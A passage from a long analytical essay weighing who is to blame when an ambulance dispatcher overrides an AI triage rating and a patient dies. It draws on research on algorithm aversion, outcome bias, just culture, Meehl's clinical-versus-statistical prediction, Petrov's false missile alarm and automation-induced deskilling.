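Two further objections also leave most of the criticism of the employee intact. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs reasons that exclude other reasons. The critic can accept this and hold that the employee should have given the AI's rating more weight than a weak impression. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate AI systems have genuine expertise, and opposes the idea that people are obliged to rely on them. But a nurse who disregards a thermometer because the patient's forehead feels cool has made a poor decision, even though the thermometer has no expertise.

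The more serious difficulty is practical, since Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. They would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on it, and some way for users to tell when to stop deferring. The chief compared the AI with his dispatchers once, some months before the death. If he has not checked since, and the screen doesn't show when the AI is unreliable, the dispatcher had weaker grounds for deferring than the 95% figure alone would provide.

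### Algorithm aversion

The dispatcher may have distrusted the AI for a reason largely unrelated to this call. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants to see why people reject an algorithm that outperforms them. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well past business students had done, using eight facts about each. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

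The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the results, one saw the model's forecasts and results, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

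Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Those who saw only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 in the control group. People who saw only their own results rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

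The effect appeared again when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also appeared when participants chose between the model and another person. Across all five studies, the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Among only those who saw the model do better, the effect remained statistically clear in three of the four studies that tested it.

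Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed only six. The mistake was to respond by betting on a worse forecaster, and not everyone did. Among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 55% of those who had seen it perform still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

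People do not always distrust algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. A dispatcher who overrides the AI is therefore not necessarily biased against it.

The dispatcher's position also differs from the participants' in ways that favour her. The participants had no information that the model lacked, but she could hear the caller. In the studies of business students, they had to accept or reject the model for ten forecasts at once, whereas she may have followed the AI on every other call that night. The experiments apply best to a dispatcher who saw the AI make a bad mistake in its first week and has discounted it ever since.

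Such a bias makes her mistake more understandable, because it feels like having learned from experience, and she may sincerely think she is being careful. But the override isn't reasonable just because the bias is common, any more than driving when tired is reasonable because many drivers are tired. Whether she is to blame depends on what she could have done about the bias. If the chief had shown her that most of her recent downgrades were wrong and she carried on as before, the bias would count against her. If nobody had given her feedback, she had little chance of noticing it, and the chief was better placed to do so because he could see the pattern across hundreds of calls. He could also have read in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) that people accept algorithms more readily when they can modify them, even slightly.

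### The case for excusing the dispatcher

The chief gave dispatchers an override because he expected the AI to be wrong sometimes. He could not tell them in advance which calls it would get wrong; if he could, he would have asked the developer to fix it. He had to rely on the dispatchers' judgement, and they will sometimes reverse a correct decision. If they are to blame for every override that turns out badly, they can override without risking blame only when they are certain, which is rare a minute into an emergency call. Someone who wants the service to have an override therefore has to accept that staff will sometimes use it mistakenly, and cannot reasonably blame them for every mistake.

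This argument is strongest if the rating was a default and weakest if it was binding, because a chief who makes the rating binding hasn't asked for the dispatcher's judgement. It also excuses only mistakes of judgement. A hospital that lets surgeons decide when to operate accepts that some of them will decide wrongly, but it still expects them to examine the patient first. Similarly, the excuse applies only if the dispatcher listened to the caller and considered what the AI's rating might mean.

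### Outcome bias and moral luck

Everyone in the building judged the dispatcher after learning that the patient had died. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* how much such knowledge can distort a judgement. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician chose a bypass operation for a man of 55 with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

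The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, and the other was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated decisions with good outcomes higher. A replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same bias.

One of Baron and Hershey's later experiments is even closer to the dispatcher's situation. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he took the $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. People judging the dispatcher likewise know that the rejected AI rating was correct, so both that knowledge and the death push them towards harshness.

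The bias also affects whom people trust afterwards. In another experiment, a student drew cards on behalf of a partner, choosing first a deck of unknown composition and then an ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 partners became more willing to let the student choose again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 less. Switching decks made more sense after a loss than after a win, so the losing student had made the better choices. A chief who takes a dispatcher off the phones after one death may be making the same mistake as the partners.

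A bad outcome is still some reason to suspect a bad decision when an investigator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept this, and designed their cases so that it didn't apply. An ambulance service can largely remove this uncertainty by listening to the recording of the call. Once investigators know what the dispatcher heard, what the screen showed her and how busy she was, the death adds nothing to their knowledge of how well she decided.

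Some philosophers doubt that blame can be fully separated from consequences. In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers on what Williams called moral luck, cases in which people's moral standing seems to depend on things they do not control. Nagel considered a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If he kills a child who runs into the road because he cannot stop in time, others blame him far more than an equally negligent driver who meets no child. But we also tend to think that people are to blame only for what they control, and the driver did not control whether a child appeared. Nagel thought that both convictions were deeply held and that neither could easily be given up.

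Moral luck of this kind makes a difference only if the dispatcher was at fault, and she was not at fault if she was careful. If she was careless, Michael Zimmerman's view that consequences add nothing to blame fits best with treating blame as a judgement about her decision. It also explains why the service should be just as concerned about a colleague whose equally careless downgrade did no harm.

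Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders will try to console him, but they would think it strange if he felt only what they feel. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. It would be natural for the dispatcher to feel it too. If she is distressed or says that she killed the patient, nobody should take that as an admission that she did wrong.

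### Just culture and the substitution test

Dangerous industries have had to turn these distinctions into rules for managers. The psychologist James Reason argued that staff will report errors and near misses only if they trust their employer to treat them fairly. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), he calls for a "just culture", in which everyone understands which conduct deserves discipline. He rejects a blanket "no blame" policy because a small share of unsafe acts are reckless, and colleagues lose respect for managers who ignore such acts.

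Reason shows when a mistake is culpable with an example from the safety consultant David Marx, in which an aircraft technician misses a crack in a fuselage. If the technician brought a work stand and bright lights, as the airline required, he was a victim of circumstance. If he only walked beneath the aircraft with a torch, he was culpable, because he chose a method that made the error much more likely. Reason adds a case in which the stand was broken, there were no strong lights and the aircraft was about to leave. He holds the airline mainly responsible in that case, even though the technician broke the same rule. Marx judges the risk that the person chose to take in the circumstances, and gives no weight to the size of the harm.

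Regulators have since divided conduct into categories. The definitions and responses below come from *Just culture*, a guide by New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority. The examples apply them to dispatchers.

| Conduct | Definition | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Unintentional slip or lapse | Console; remedial action | She changes the priority of the wrong call |
| At-risk | Knowing departure from a rule or standard practice, believing the risk insignificant or justified | Coach; remedial action | She skips a required second opinion because the caller sounds calm |
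| Repeated at-risk | Continuing to depart from the rule or practice | Remedial or punitive action | She keeps skipping it after coaching |
| Reckless | Conscious disregard of a substantial or unjustifiable risk | Punitive action | She lowers ratings without listening to callers |

An honest misjudgement under a default fits none of these categories well. The dispatcher meant to lower the rating, so her mistake was not a slip, and she broke no rule, so it was not at-risk conduct as defined. The *Just Culture Guide* (2017), used in Los Angeles County, comes closer, with a category of "justifiable choice" and a question about whether the employee believed, mistakenly but in good faith, that the risk was insignificant or justifiable.

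For harder cases, Reason recommends the substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston, an airline training captain. A manager imagines someone from the same workplace, with similar training and experience, in the employee's place and seeing events as they unfolded. If that person would probably have acted the same way, blame serves no purpose and may hide a fault in the system. Managers can also ask the employee's peers whether they could be sure they would have acted differently. A just culture guide from NHS Improvement, an English health service body, includes the test, and the Finnish transport agency Traficom's *Decision making chart* has a question about whether the employee had worse training or less experience than her peers.

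The test substitutes another dispatcher, so it doesn't matter that the AI would have done better. The test has two weaknesses. First, colleagues who know that the patient died will find it easy to say they would have left the rating alone. The service could avoid this by playing them the recording among several others, showing the AI's rating but not the outcome. Second, the test compares the dispatcher only with her peers. If algorithm aversion is widespread in the control room, most of them would lower the rating too, and she would pass. That is a good reason not to single her out, but the override might still have been a poor decision, and the chief would have a problem across the whole control room.

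Sidney Dekker, who also writes on safety, is more sceptical of the categories. In *Line Drawing*, a review of the second edition of Dekker's *Just Culture*, Darby (2012) quotes him as calling the division into errors, at-risk acts and recklessness "really quite useless" by itself, because somebody still has to decide where each act belongs. In the ambulance service that would naturally be the chief, who has a stake in the answer because his override policy looks sound if the dispatcher was reckless. Dekker recommends that a separate safety department deal with incidents, which would at least stop her direct manager from making the decision.

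### Whether punishment would stop staff overriding

If the service punishes dispatchers for wrong overrides but not for leaving wrong ratings in place, the safest course for each of them is never to override. They would be tempted to leave a rating in place even when they could hear that the AI had made a mistake, and patients would lose the protection that overrides were supposed to give them.

The incentive is plausible, but Reason's argument is about reporting, so it is not direct evidence of how staff will use an override. An employee can hide a near miss by keeping quiet, but software can log every override, so fear would have to stop dispatchers from overriding at all. Some discouragement might even be useful if dispatchers override too often, as the experiments on algorithm aversion suggest some would. Whether a service should worry more about too many overrides or too few depends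 on how many of them are right.

The service can discipline dispatchers for bad overrides without frightening careful staff if it judges how they decided, whether or not anyone was hurt. A dispatcher who lowers a rating without listening to the caller would face the same discipline even if the patient recovered, while one who listened carefully and was wrong would face none. In a case that Darby recounts from Dekker's book, a court fined a Boeing 747 captain £1,500 for negligently endangering his passengers after he almost hit a hotel on the approach to Heathrow, and his airline demoted him to first officer. Whether or not the verdict was right, he was punished although nobody was hurt. Such a policy works only if staff believe that managers will apply it as written after a death, when the pressure to find someone to punish is greatest.

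Repetition also matters, but a count of wrong overrides can mislead. A dispatcher may make more wrong overrides because she takes more calls, or because colleagues pass her the difficult calls. If her rate is still high after allowing for that, she may need training, and under the *Just Culture Guide* repeated human error can eventually count as at-risk behaviour. If she has had the training and carries on carelessly, sanctions are justified. Dekker would abolish all financial and professional penalties after an incident, and warns that staff quickly come to see even retraining as punishment. His advice is good for a single honest mistake, but much less convincing for someone who keeps exposing patients to a risk she has been told about, because the service has to protect future callers whatever it thinks she deserves.

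### Three versions of the dispatcher

Suppose first that the dispatcher had a specific reason for overriding the AI. It works from a transcript of the caller's words, and she could hear the patient chatting normally in the background. He collapsed ten minutes later. She had information the AI lacked that bore directly on how ill he was, so even on Lange's account she was entitled to stop deferring to it. Lange suggests that a user in this position could ask the AI for an updated assessment. If she could have typed in what she heard and got a new rating within seconds, a critic might fault her for not doing so. Otherwise she is not to blame, unless the rating was binding, and even then she had a respectable reason for breaking the rule.

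A hunch is harder to judge. Suppose the caller reminded her of people who exaggerate, and she could not say why. Experienced staff notice things they cannot put into words, but a hunch can also be a prejudice about someone's manner or accent. She should have wanted better grounds, because she knew that the AI was more accurate overall and that a wrong downgrade could kill, while leaving the rating alone risked sending an ambulance sooner than necessary. Her blame is fairly small if the chief had told staff to go with their instincts, or had never told them how their instincts compared with the AI. It is greater if he had required a reason for each downgrade and she made one up. For a first mistake in good faith, coaching is more suitable than punishment.

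Now suppose she resents the system and lowers its ratings to show that she is still in charge. The case for excuse does not cover her, because the override was for exercising judgement about callers and she did not use it for that. She would be just as much at fault if the patient had lived. Whether she was reckless depends on the definition. The New Zealand CAA's definition requires her to have consciously disregarded a risk, which she did not do if she sincerely thought the AI was useless. But Marx, as the safety magazine SHP summarises him, counts conduct as reckless when the danger would be obvious to any reasonable person, and lowering an urgent rating out of spite meets that standard.

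Investigators should be careful about inferring from her opinions that she overrode the AI out of resentment. A dispatcher can resent the AI, complain about it and still have changed the rating because she heard the patient chatting in the background. A better test is whether she would have changed the same rating had it come from a colleague she respected. Her record would help answer that, since someone who overrides out of resentment probably does so on many calls. It would also show how long her managers had been able to see the pattern while leaving her with the power to override.

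## The view that the senior figure left staff too much authority

Managers who can see that a dispatcher overrides the AI badly, and still let her do it, are partly to blame for what she does next. On this view, the operations chief was at fault earlier, when he let any dispatcher reverse any rating alone even though he knew that the AI was right in 95% of calls and his dispatchers in 80%. Given those figures, the argument goes, he should have expected many mistakes like hers.

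Suppose the chief had tested the AI and the dispatchers on the same 1,000 calls. The AI would have got 50 wrong and the dispatchers 200. Even in the best case for the dispatchers, where they were right about all 50 calls the AI got wrong, they would have been wrong about 200 that it got right. A dispatcher who overrode the AI whenever she disagreed would therefore introduce at least four errors for every one she removed. Real dispatchers might be better at choosing when to override, and field studies can test whether they are, but the chief had no grounds for assuming it. He could have known that some patients would wait longer because a dispatcher had overridden a correct rating, even though he could not have known that this patient would die on this night.

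Someone can foresee deaths without being to blame for them. A city that builds a road, for example, can predict that people will die on it. The chief is to blame only if he could have kept most of the benefit of letting staff override the AI while preventing many of the wrong overrides. Anyone who holds this view must therefore explain which overrides are worth having, and the best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl.

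### Meehl and the broken leg

In a 1954 book, Meehl compared two ways of predicting what people will do. In clinical prediction, a professional judges a case from the information about it. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the information the same way every time. The sociologist Ernest Burgess had already compared the two for prisoners on parole. A simple count of 21 favourable factors was much better than psychiatrists at predicting who would fail on parole, although the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided.

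Later research mostly supported Meehl's view. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces part of a preface that Meehl wrote in 1996, by which time 136 studies had compared clinicians with formulas. No more than 5% of them found the clinicians more accurate, and in many of the others the two methods did about equally well.

Meehl allowed one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the formula, because they would know without statistics that the professor will probably stay at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the researcher's data contained none.

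The exception covers only facts that the formula leaves out, that are well established, and that practically settle the matter by themselves. Such facts are rare, and Meehl thought that people who are free to depart from a formula far too often believe they have found one.

This gives ambulance dispatchers a limited right to override the AI. Suppose the AI works from a transcript of the call, and a passing crew radios in that the "unconscious" man was asleep on a bench and is now walking home. A dispatcher should then lower the rating. Hearing the patient chat normally in the background is hardly a broken leg, because people having heart attacks can talk, though on Lange's account it entitled the dispatcher to stop deferring. A chief who followed Meehl would not have let her lower an urgent rating on that evidence alone. If he did let her, and she used the power carefully, the chief is at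 fault.

### Formal and real authority

A chief can announce that the AI now sets priorities and still leave the decision with his staff. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can overrule a subordinate's proposals. But if the subordinate knows much more than the boss and wants roughly the same things, the boss will usually approve them, and the subordinate then has real authority.

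On each call, the dispatcher is in the boss's position and the AI in the subordinate's. She can reverse any of the AI's ratings, so she has the right to decide, whatever the chief announced. The AI has real authority only as long as she follows its ratings. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that a machine's output can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, for instance if staff must justify overriding it. The chief had no such rule, so a dispatcher could undo his delegation on any call.

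The shift supervisor may have had the right to restore the AI's rating, but that would have been little protection. Aghion and Tirole show that urgency, overload and lenient rules give subordinates more real authority, even when a superior keeps the right to overrule them. On a busy night, the supervisor might not notice a downgrade until the ambulance had gone elsewhere.

The economists' model also helps show when giving someone final authority does damage. The boss's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus a term for her effort to learn about the options. E is the probability that she finds out which project is best for her, and B is her gain from that project. If she doesn't find out, she approves her subordinate's proposal. He knows enough to make one with probability e, and it gives her a fraction α of B on average.

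For the ambulance service, the AI's 95% accuracy can stand in for eα. If the dispatcher learns the right priority for certain on 4% of calls and accepts the AI's rating on the rest, the service gets 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.95, or 95.2%, of its ratings right. Letting her override the AI then improves accuracy slightly and never makes a rating worse.

That favorable result depends on the model's assumption that the boss learns either everything or nothing, and knows which. A real dispatcher can mistake a hunch for knowledge. If she also acts on hunches in another 10% of calls and is right in 80% of those, the service's accuracy falls to 93.7%, below what the AI would achieve alone. If the AI is equally accurate on every kind of call, letting her override it does more good than harm only if she acts on hunches in fewer than about 1.3% of calls.

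*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that an AI can acquire real authority by choosing which options to present and how to frame them, even if managers still approve every decision. Where that happens, it is odd to complain that staff had too much authority. But the dispatcher heard the caller herself, so the AI did not control what she knew.

The chief also could have narrowed the staff's power to override the AI at any time in the months before the death. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and decision rights can only be lent.

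### Objections to narrowing the override

Staff may be the only people who can notice a rare failure of the AI, and they may sense that something is wrong before they can say what. A rule that demands a decisive fact could stop them from acting and discourage them from speaking up. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation for large differences in experience and standing that get in the way of communication. If the gradient is steep enough, junior staff keep their concerns to themselves. A new dispatcher who has heard for weeks that the AI is better than she is may say nothing even when it has plainly mixed up two callers.

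Another objection is that an average is a poor guide to an unusual case. The psychologist Gordon Allport complained that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl's side had a good reply, that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would be foolish to ignore whether the gun held one bullet or five. But the reply works only if the statistics describe the case at hand. The chief measured the AI's accuracy on an ordinary mix of calls. During a chemical leak, when callers describe symptoms that rarely appeared in those calls, the 95% figure may not apply, and the dispatchers may realise this long before anyone has new figures.

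Some decisions also call for a human for reasons other than accuracy. A parent who may lose custody of a child can reasonably want a person to listen and to answer for the result, even if a machine would be right slightly more often, and some laws require a human in charge. These reasons matter less for emergency calls, because a caller with chest pain mainly wants the ambulance to come quickly. Where these reasons are strong, they count against delegating the decision to an AI at all, but they do little to support delegating it and then letting any employee reverse the result.

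Finally, a narrow override may make staff less careful. Aghion and Tirole found that giving subordinates more real authority encourages them to take the initiative. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes an economic model with a similar implication, in which an employer may choose not to delegate to a better-performing AI because staff would then put less effort into their own judgement. A chief could defend an open override on these grounds, accepting some bad overrides to keep dispatchers attentive, but he would need evidence that the extra attention saved more patients than the bad overrides harmed.

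### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

The standard example of why people should be able to overrule machines is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's decision on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, he was commanding a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computers reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov told headquarters that it was a false alarm, and he was right. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says that high clouds above a missile base in Montana probably reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors.

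Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said it had passed 28 or 29 checks and received the highest reliability rating, which struck him as too good to be true. Other operators watching for missiles told him they had registered none. According to a case study by Chatham House, a London policy institute, he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, so he was unusually ready to suspect a fault. He also thought the attack made no sense. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Even so, he later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50.

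He may not have broken any rule. The BBC says he breached his instructions, because the protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts. Forden and colleagues write that his centre's job was to validate the satellites' warnings before passing them on. If so, the warnings were closer to advice, and he was doing the work his superiors had given him.

The case does show that a person can catch a machine's error by using knowledge that its designers left out. It also exposes a weakness in Meehl's exception. Nothing Petrov knew was as decisive as a broken leg, so under a strict version of the rule he should have accepted the computer's warning. His judgement was still sound, because confirming a false alarm was the more dangerous mistake and could have helped start a nuclear war. Rejecting a real alarm would also have been serious, since the Soviet leadership would have lost warning time,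 but it could still have retaliated.

An override rule should therefore consider how bad each kind of error would be, as well as how likely it is. For the dispatcher, this instead favors keeping an urgent rating, because wrongly lowering it is usually far more dangerous than wrongly leaving it in place. Petrov's example supports letting dispatchers raise the AI's ratings freely, but it gives little support for letting them lower urgent ratings on a hunch.

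Petrov's decision was also probably not the only safeguard against nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, praises Petrov's judgement but disputes the popular story in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). At least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed the alarm, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. If none had, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the leadership could have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

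Petrov could tell his superiors that a warning was false, but he could not launch missiles or stop others from launching them. The dispatcher had more power over her patient than Petrov had over the missiles, because her downgrade took effect at once and nobody else had to agree.

A false alarm in the United States four years earlier shows that standard procedure can provide the check, without one person's defiance. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a computer at the American command centre in Colorado with a training tape that simulated a huge Soviet attack, and missile crews prepared to launch. Standard procedure included looking at the raw satellite data, and Forden and colleagues report that leaders discovered the mistake when they did so and saw no launches.

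### Narrowing the power without abolishing it

The objections are strongest against a service that never lets staff override the AI. The chief could instead have let dispatchers raise any rating but lower an urgent one only if they could name a fact the AI lacked or explain why the call was unlike those he had tested it on. That rule would have allowed overrides in the cases of the passing crew's message, the mixed-up callers and the chemical leak, but not an override based only on a caller sounding like someone who exaggerates.

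A dispatcher may still sense a failure that she can't explain. She needs some way to raise the alarm, such as asking a colleague to listen, but not the power to send the ambulance elsewhere on her own. The delay would matter, but this patient would not be the one waiting, because the urgent rating would stand in the meantime. Some correct overrides would still be lost. A narrow power is worth having if those losses do less harm than the wrong overrides it prevents, and on the chief's figures they probably do.

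A dispatcher can also record a hunch as a fact. She might write "caller calm, patient stable" when nothing she heard suggested either. A reason that someone can check against the recording is harder to invent, but the chief's rule limits dispatchers' authority in practice only if someone does check.

Staff must also trust the senior figure to support them when they use the authority they still have. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook, and Forden and colleagues report that he believed investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for a system the military had rushed into service.

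### What the chief should have done beforehand

Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, argues for looking beyond the employee in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." The chief has to answer for the override policy, but whether he is also to blame depends on how he arrived at it.

He should have measured how often dispatchers were right to change the AI's rating. Before the launch, he could have played them recorded calls with the rating on the screen and compared their changes with what the ambulance crews had found.

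He should also have set the terms according to how serious a mistake would be. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, suggests delegating routine and reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for those that are costly or hard to reverse. Sending an ambulance unnecessarily is usually reversible, because a controller can recall it, but lowering an urgent rating may not be. The dispatchers needed these terms in writing. They also needed a plain account of what information the AI receives, because they couldn't spot a fact it lacked without knowing what it had.

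After the launch, he should have kept checking whether the dispatchers' downgrades were right. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence about it accumulates, instead of fixing it in advance. The same reasoning applies to the dispatchers' authority to override the AI. He should have narrowed that authority further if most of their downgrades turned out to be wrong, and widened it if most were right. He should not have tried to eliminate overrides. Janet Bastiman, chief data scientist at Napier AI, warns in ITPro's article that an override rate near zero is "a red flag", since it usually means reviewers have stopped evaluating what the AI proposes.

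A chief would not be to blame for this death if he kept an open override because his tests showed that dispatchers' changes saved more patients than they harmed. If he never checked whether their changes helped, he was at fault even before the patient called.

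## The view that too much had been automated

If the chief had checked his dispatchers' downgrades and found most of them wrong, he would still have needed to find out why. The dispatchers may never have been good enough to have the power to override, or the AI may have made them worse. Before the launch they rated every call themselves. Since then the AI has rated the calls, and a dispatcher steps in only when something strikes her as odd. On this view, the chief took away the practice, context and feedback that people need to override well, but still let the dispatchers override. The dispatcher decided badly because he had put her in a position where she was likely to, so most of the blame is his.

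### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the people running industrial processes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she warned that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes as an arbitrary collection of tasks. Losing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Yet Bainbridge's first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it, is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution becomes.

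In the ambulance service, the AI handles calls about sprained ankles and obvious heart attacks, while the dispatcher has to notice the strange call that the AI gets wrong. But she learned to recognize strange calls by rating hundreds of ordinary ones, which she no longer does.

When too much is automated, a dispatcher loses her skill first. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on doctors, summarises the usual account, which is that people who hand a task to a machine lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. A dispatcher who leaves the AI's rating in place never finds out whether she would have rated the call correctly herself.

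An operator who only monitors a system may also lose track of what is going on, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. She has fewer chances to understand the system and may not be ready when she has to act. This part of the argument only partly fits the dispatcher. She was talking to the caller, so she knew as much about the patient as she ever had. But she may not have known how the AI arrives at its ratings, or what happened to the patients whose ratings she had lowered before.

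An opaque output makes both problems worse. If the screen shows only the word "urgent", she can't see whether the AI picked up a phrase she missed or misheard one. She can only compare the rating with her own impression, which is now less reliable.

Showing staff more of the AI's reasoning seems a natural way to fix this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this on 240 people with ordinary experience of used cars, who judged whether asking prices were reasonable with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

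Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. If they had overridden advice at random, three-quarters of the overrides would have replaced correct advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at spotting the AI's mistakes. The separate verdicts didn't help them spot mistakes, and people who saw them agreed with the AI more whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Explanations also made people follow correct advice more often, without making them measurably better at catching errors.

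This result is a problem for anyone who blames opacity alone. It is also a problem for the broader view that too much had been automated, because the participants were lay people with no professional skill to lose, and they still made poor decisions about when to override. A wrong override is therefore weak evidence that automation has eroded someone's skill.

### Evidence that people lose skill

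*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines people as having lost skill if they now decide worse without the AI than they would have if they had never used it. Nobody can observe the same people both after using the AI and as they would have been without ever using it, so researchers have to find a fair comparison, which has proved difficult.

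#### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

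Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later group contained more men, who have adenomas more often, which should, if anything, have raised the rate. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI arrived.

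*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The two groups of patients differed, and there were only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas per examination did not clearly fall, and the doctors found advanced ones as often as before. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument. This matters because the centres became much busier, and doctors in a hurry could miss adenomas without having lost any skill. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from the waiting list and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI.

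One of the study's own figures also suggests other causes. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The rate would fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushing, but it could also fall if the doctors had become less attentive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

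#### Colonoscopy in Norway

A newer trial had a better design for detecting lasting harm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

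| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did clearly better or worse afterwards than before. A modest loss is still possible, because some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could hide a decline. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they had little reason to come to depend on it.

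Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the effect disappears once doctors stop using the AI, the Polish doctors had probably changed how they paid attention rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

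Like the Polish doctors, the dispatcher works with AI every day. But the Polish study measured what doctors noticed without help, while she had the AI's answer in front of her and rejected it.

#### Experiments with puzzles and fractions

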